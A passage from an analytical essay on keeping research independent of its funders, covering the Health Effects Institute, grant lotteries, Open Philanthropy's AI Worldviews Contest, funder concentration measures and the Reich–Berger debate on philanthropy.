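The most thorough attempt to separate the people who fund research from the people who choose it is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies how air pollution affects health. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, by its former president (Greenbaum, 2022), traces the Institute to a 1977 law that required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each produced science to defend itself. In 1980 they set up the Institute together.

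EPA says it provides half of the Institute's core funds, and that 28 companies that make or sell vehicles or engines provide the rest. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million. The money reaches scientists in stages:

1. EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and this committee picks studies by open competition.
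3. A separate review committee, which had no part in picking the studies, examines the results.
4. The Institute publishes all results, favourable or not, with the reviewers' commentary.

The third step means that nobody reviews a study they chose to fund. The fourth addresses the problem Oostrom found in drug trials, where much of the sponsors' advantage came from which results were published. The Institute also takes no position on policy, because its board fears that readers would suspect later findings had been shaped to support that position.

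The Institute's hardest test was the Harvard Six Cities study, which reported in 1993 that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted of the six American cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other risks. The finding supported expensive new rules on fine particles, and industry wanted to see the data. EPA, industry and Congress called for a reanalysis. The Institute's team had full access, and in 2000 it largely confirmed both the original result and that of a larger study by the American Cancer Society.

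Carmakers provided half of the Institute's money, yet it endorsed a finding that was bad for their business. This is rare direct evidence that an institution can contradict its funders. But the other half came from an agency that wanted to regulate, so the finding suited one of the two sponsors. The Institute is balanced because its two funders want different answers, whereas the plane-tree foundation has no opposing funder to balance it.

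The reanalysis didn't end the argument. The data stayed confidential to protect participants' medical privacy, and in 2013 Republicans in the House of Representatives subpoenaed EPA for the data, complaining that the agency was basing regulations on secret science. People who distrusted the original researchers had little reason to trust a reanalysis they also couldn't check. Congress had raised doubts about the Institute much earlier. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, responded to a request to examine the Institute's structure, credibility and cost-effectiveness.

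The sponsors also keep some influence over the agenda. The Institute plans its research in five-year periods, partly to meet their needs, and renews its funding on the same schedule. An important question that interested neither EPA nor the carmakers could go unstudied for a long time. Greenbaum presents this as a strength, because research that decision-makers don't want won't change their decisions, but it also limits the Institute's independence.

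HEI Energy, the Institute's oil and gas affiliate, has copied the two-committee structure. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) suggests looser versions for computer science. Companies would give money to organisations rather than to named researchers, and reviewers with no ties to the company would choose projects without seeing the applicants' names. Universities would also take a large cut of company grants and spend it on subjects companies avoid.

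Kirkham also proposes that papers supported by large companies should not count fully towards promotion. A similar policy worked in Holman and Bruner's simulation, where giving public money to the most productive scientists backfired unless the agency ignored company-funded output. Kirkham's proposals have not been tested, and the promotion rule would be hard on a young scientist whose best work needed Google's data.

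### Drawing lots

An independent committee still has its own preferences. The argument for replacing some of its decisions with a lottery is that reviewers are poor at telling good proposals apart. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, report that reviewers of the same proposal agree little, and in some studies not at all. Review may separate sound proposals from flawed ones, but it is worse at distinguishing among the best. The best rejected proposals do as well on citations, on average, as the accepted ones. If so, a funder loses little by choosing among the best at random.

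Every scheme in the three countries that have done most to try this keeps some expert review:

- In New Zealand, the Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants of up to NZ$150,000, which are for unusual ideas. Reviewers first check that a proposal is workable and could change its field.
- In Switzerland, the National Science Foundation ranks proposals in the usual way and draws lots only among those near the cut-off that its panels can't separate. It extended this to all its grant schemes in 2021.
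- In the United Kingdom, the British Academy began drawing lots in 2022 among applications for its small grants, worth up to £10,000, that reviewers judge good enough to fund.

In a survey of New Zealand applicants, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent opposed it. Only 40 per cent would have accepted one for other kinds of grant. Support was higher among applicants who had won. Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application.

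After introducing its lottery, the British Academy reported more applications from ethnic-minority researchers, more awards to them, and awards to a wider range of universities. Reviewers' preferences may have been holding these researchers back, or more of them may have applied because the lottery was new and well publicised. A change in who wins also doesn't show that the winners studied anything different.

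A partial lottery passes on any bias in the first check. Suppose fifty fungus researchers and fifty soil researchers apply to the plane-tree foundation, and its reviewers judge forty of the fungus researchers and ten of the soil researchers good enough. If the foundation then draws ten winners at random, it will fund, on average, eight fungus projects and two soil projects. The soil researchers do better than they would with a committee that picked ten fungus projects, but they still get only a fifth of the grants. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against scientists with a history of risky work. Most of the bias arose at the first stage, which partial lotteries keep, where panels read a short description and a CV.

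### Paying people to disagree

A funder can also reward people for arguing that it is wrong. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on two questions. One was how likely it was that by 2043 somebody would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The other was how likely such a system, if built by 2070, was to escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. A panel of Open Philanthropy's staff judged essays by how much they informed its thinking, so an essay could win even if the panel did not accept its conclusion.

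The six winners mostly argued that the danger was smaller or further off than many people in the field believed. One of the two first prizes went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, who argued that real interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within thirty years, because people would then have less reason to save. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed the argument that AI systems will suddenly diverge from their training because humans diverged from what evolution selected for. A second-prize essay estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that AI systems would, by default, learn to deceive their makers.

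The contest doesn't seem to have reduced the funder's concern, since its spending on AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. But spending is a poor measure of whether the essays changed anyone's mind. A donor who halved its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe might still think the subject badly underfunded, and AI systems were improving quickly in the meantime. Better evidence would be how far each judge's probabilities moved after reading the winning essays, and whether the essays changed any grant decisions.

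The contest was still unusual, since few foundations pay outsiders to argue that their main worry is exaggerated. But the funder's own staff decided which objections were good, which weakened the contest as a remedy. Each first prize was $50,000, which is generous for an essay but won't support a laboratory, so a soil scientist who won such a prize from the plane-tree foundation would have made her point but would still need a job.

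### How many funders is several?

If concentration is the problem, the obvious remedy is more funders. Counting names is misleading when one of them gives most of the money. Economists who study monopoly use a better measure, the effective number:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of each funder's share squared)

Four funders of equal size have an effective number of four. The formula gives about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026 using Manifund's estimates of AI safety philanthropy, even though the 2026 list has thirteen funders. These figures assume that the funders judge independently. If, hypothetically, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving always agreed, the 2026 figure would fall to 2.2.

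The Alignment Project shows both the appeal and the limits of adding funders. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and the fund has grown since. Its grantees don't depend on any one backer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and a government institute leads the project. But all applicants go through one process, based on one idea of what alignment research is, so for them it is in effect a single funder. Two of the backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also share an adviser.

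Pooling decisions among funders matters most for unusual ideas. Suppose each of five funders has a 20 per cent chance of liking an unusual proposal. If they judge it separately and any one of them can pay for it, it has a 67 per cent chance of being funded. If they pool their money and decide by majority vote, the chance is 6 per cent. If all five follow the same adviser, it is 20 per cent, the same as with one funder. Adding funders therefore helps unorthodox researchers only if the funders are free to disagree and to act alone.

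### What the remedies cost

Independent grant competitions take up researchers' time. Schweiger and colleagues cite studies estimating that a single proposal takes 25 to 50 days of work. When 10 to 25 per cent of proposals succeed, applicants collectively spend 100 to 500 days for each project funded. These estimates rely on researchers' own reports, which may be inaccurate. One Australian study found that applicants bore 85 per cent of the cost of a grant competition, so replacing the committee with a lottery saves little unless the application forms are also shortened.

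Safeguards can also exclude the people who know the most about a field. In a small field, nearly everyone who can spot a bad proposal has worked with the applicant or taken the same funder's money. Outsiders have fewer of these ties, but a confident applicant may fool them more easily.

The drawback large donors mention most is the loss of bold bets. In a July 2026 discussion hosted by Asterisk, Berger compared much of Coefficient Giving's work to venture capital, where perhaps one bet in a hundred produces the value of the whole portfolio. A committee that had to defend each grant would reject most such bets, including the one that would have succeeded. Rob Reich, his opponent, agreed that demanding quick, measurable results ruins what philanthropy does best.

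Reich and Berger disagreed about what donors owe everyone else. Reich regards large-scale giving as a form of power, because it uses private money to gain public influence, and he thinks power in a democracy deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude. Berger sees it as a larger version of the small gifts ordinary people make, and thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves people too little room to act on their own idea of a good world.

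Reich replied that this doesn't explain why the public should support such giving with tax breaks and limited accountability. Berger himself had pointed out that the subsidy for a donor in the top tax bracket can approach two to one. Reich's argument is stronger, since a donor who only wants to express herself can do so without a tax deduction.

Berger's stronger argument is that requiring donors to win over the American public first could leave some people with no one to fund what they need. The people who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and can't pay much for one, so politicians and drug companies have little reason to fund it. This argument justifies having donors who answer to no electorate, but it doesn't justify having only one such donor in a field.

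Reich wants philanthropists to pay for long experiments and then "audition" the results before the public, which decides whether to adopt them. This suits a school programme better than a research field, because voters can see whether children learn to read. To judge the plane-tree foundation's work, a city council would have to ask experts, most of whom the foundation trained.

Reich also advised newly rich donors to give through organisations that pool money, and named Coefficient Giving as a good one. He reasoned that donors want to be effective, to spend their fortunes within their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, and can rarely manage all three alone. But if many of them took his advice, the power he wants the public to scrutinise would end up in fewer hands. A pooled fund could reduce this concentration by giving a dozen people separate budgets and letting each of them back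 projects the others dislike. *Asterisk* disclosed under the transcript that Coefficient Giving funds it and that it keeps full editorial control. It gave one of big philanthropy's best-known critics plenty of space, but readers can't tell which other debates it might have held.
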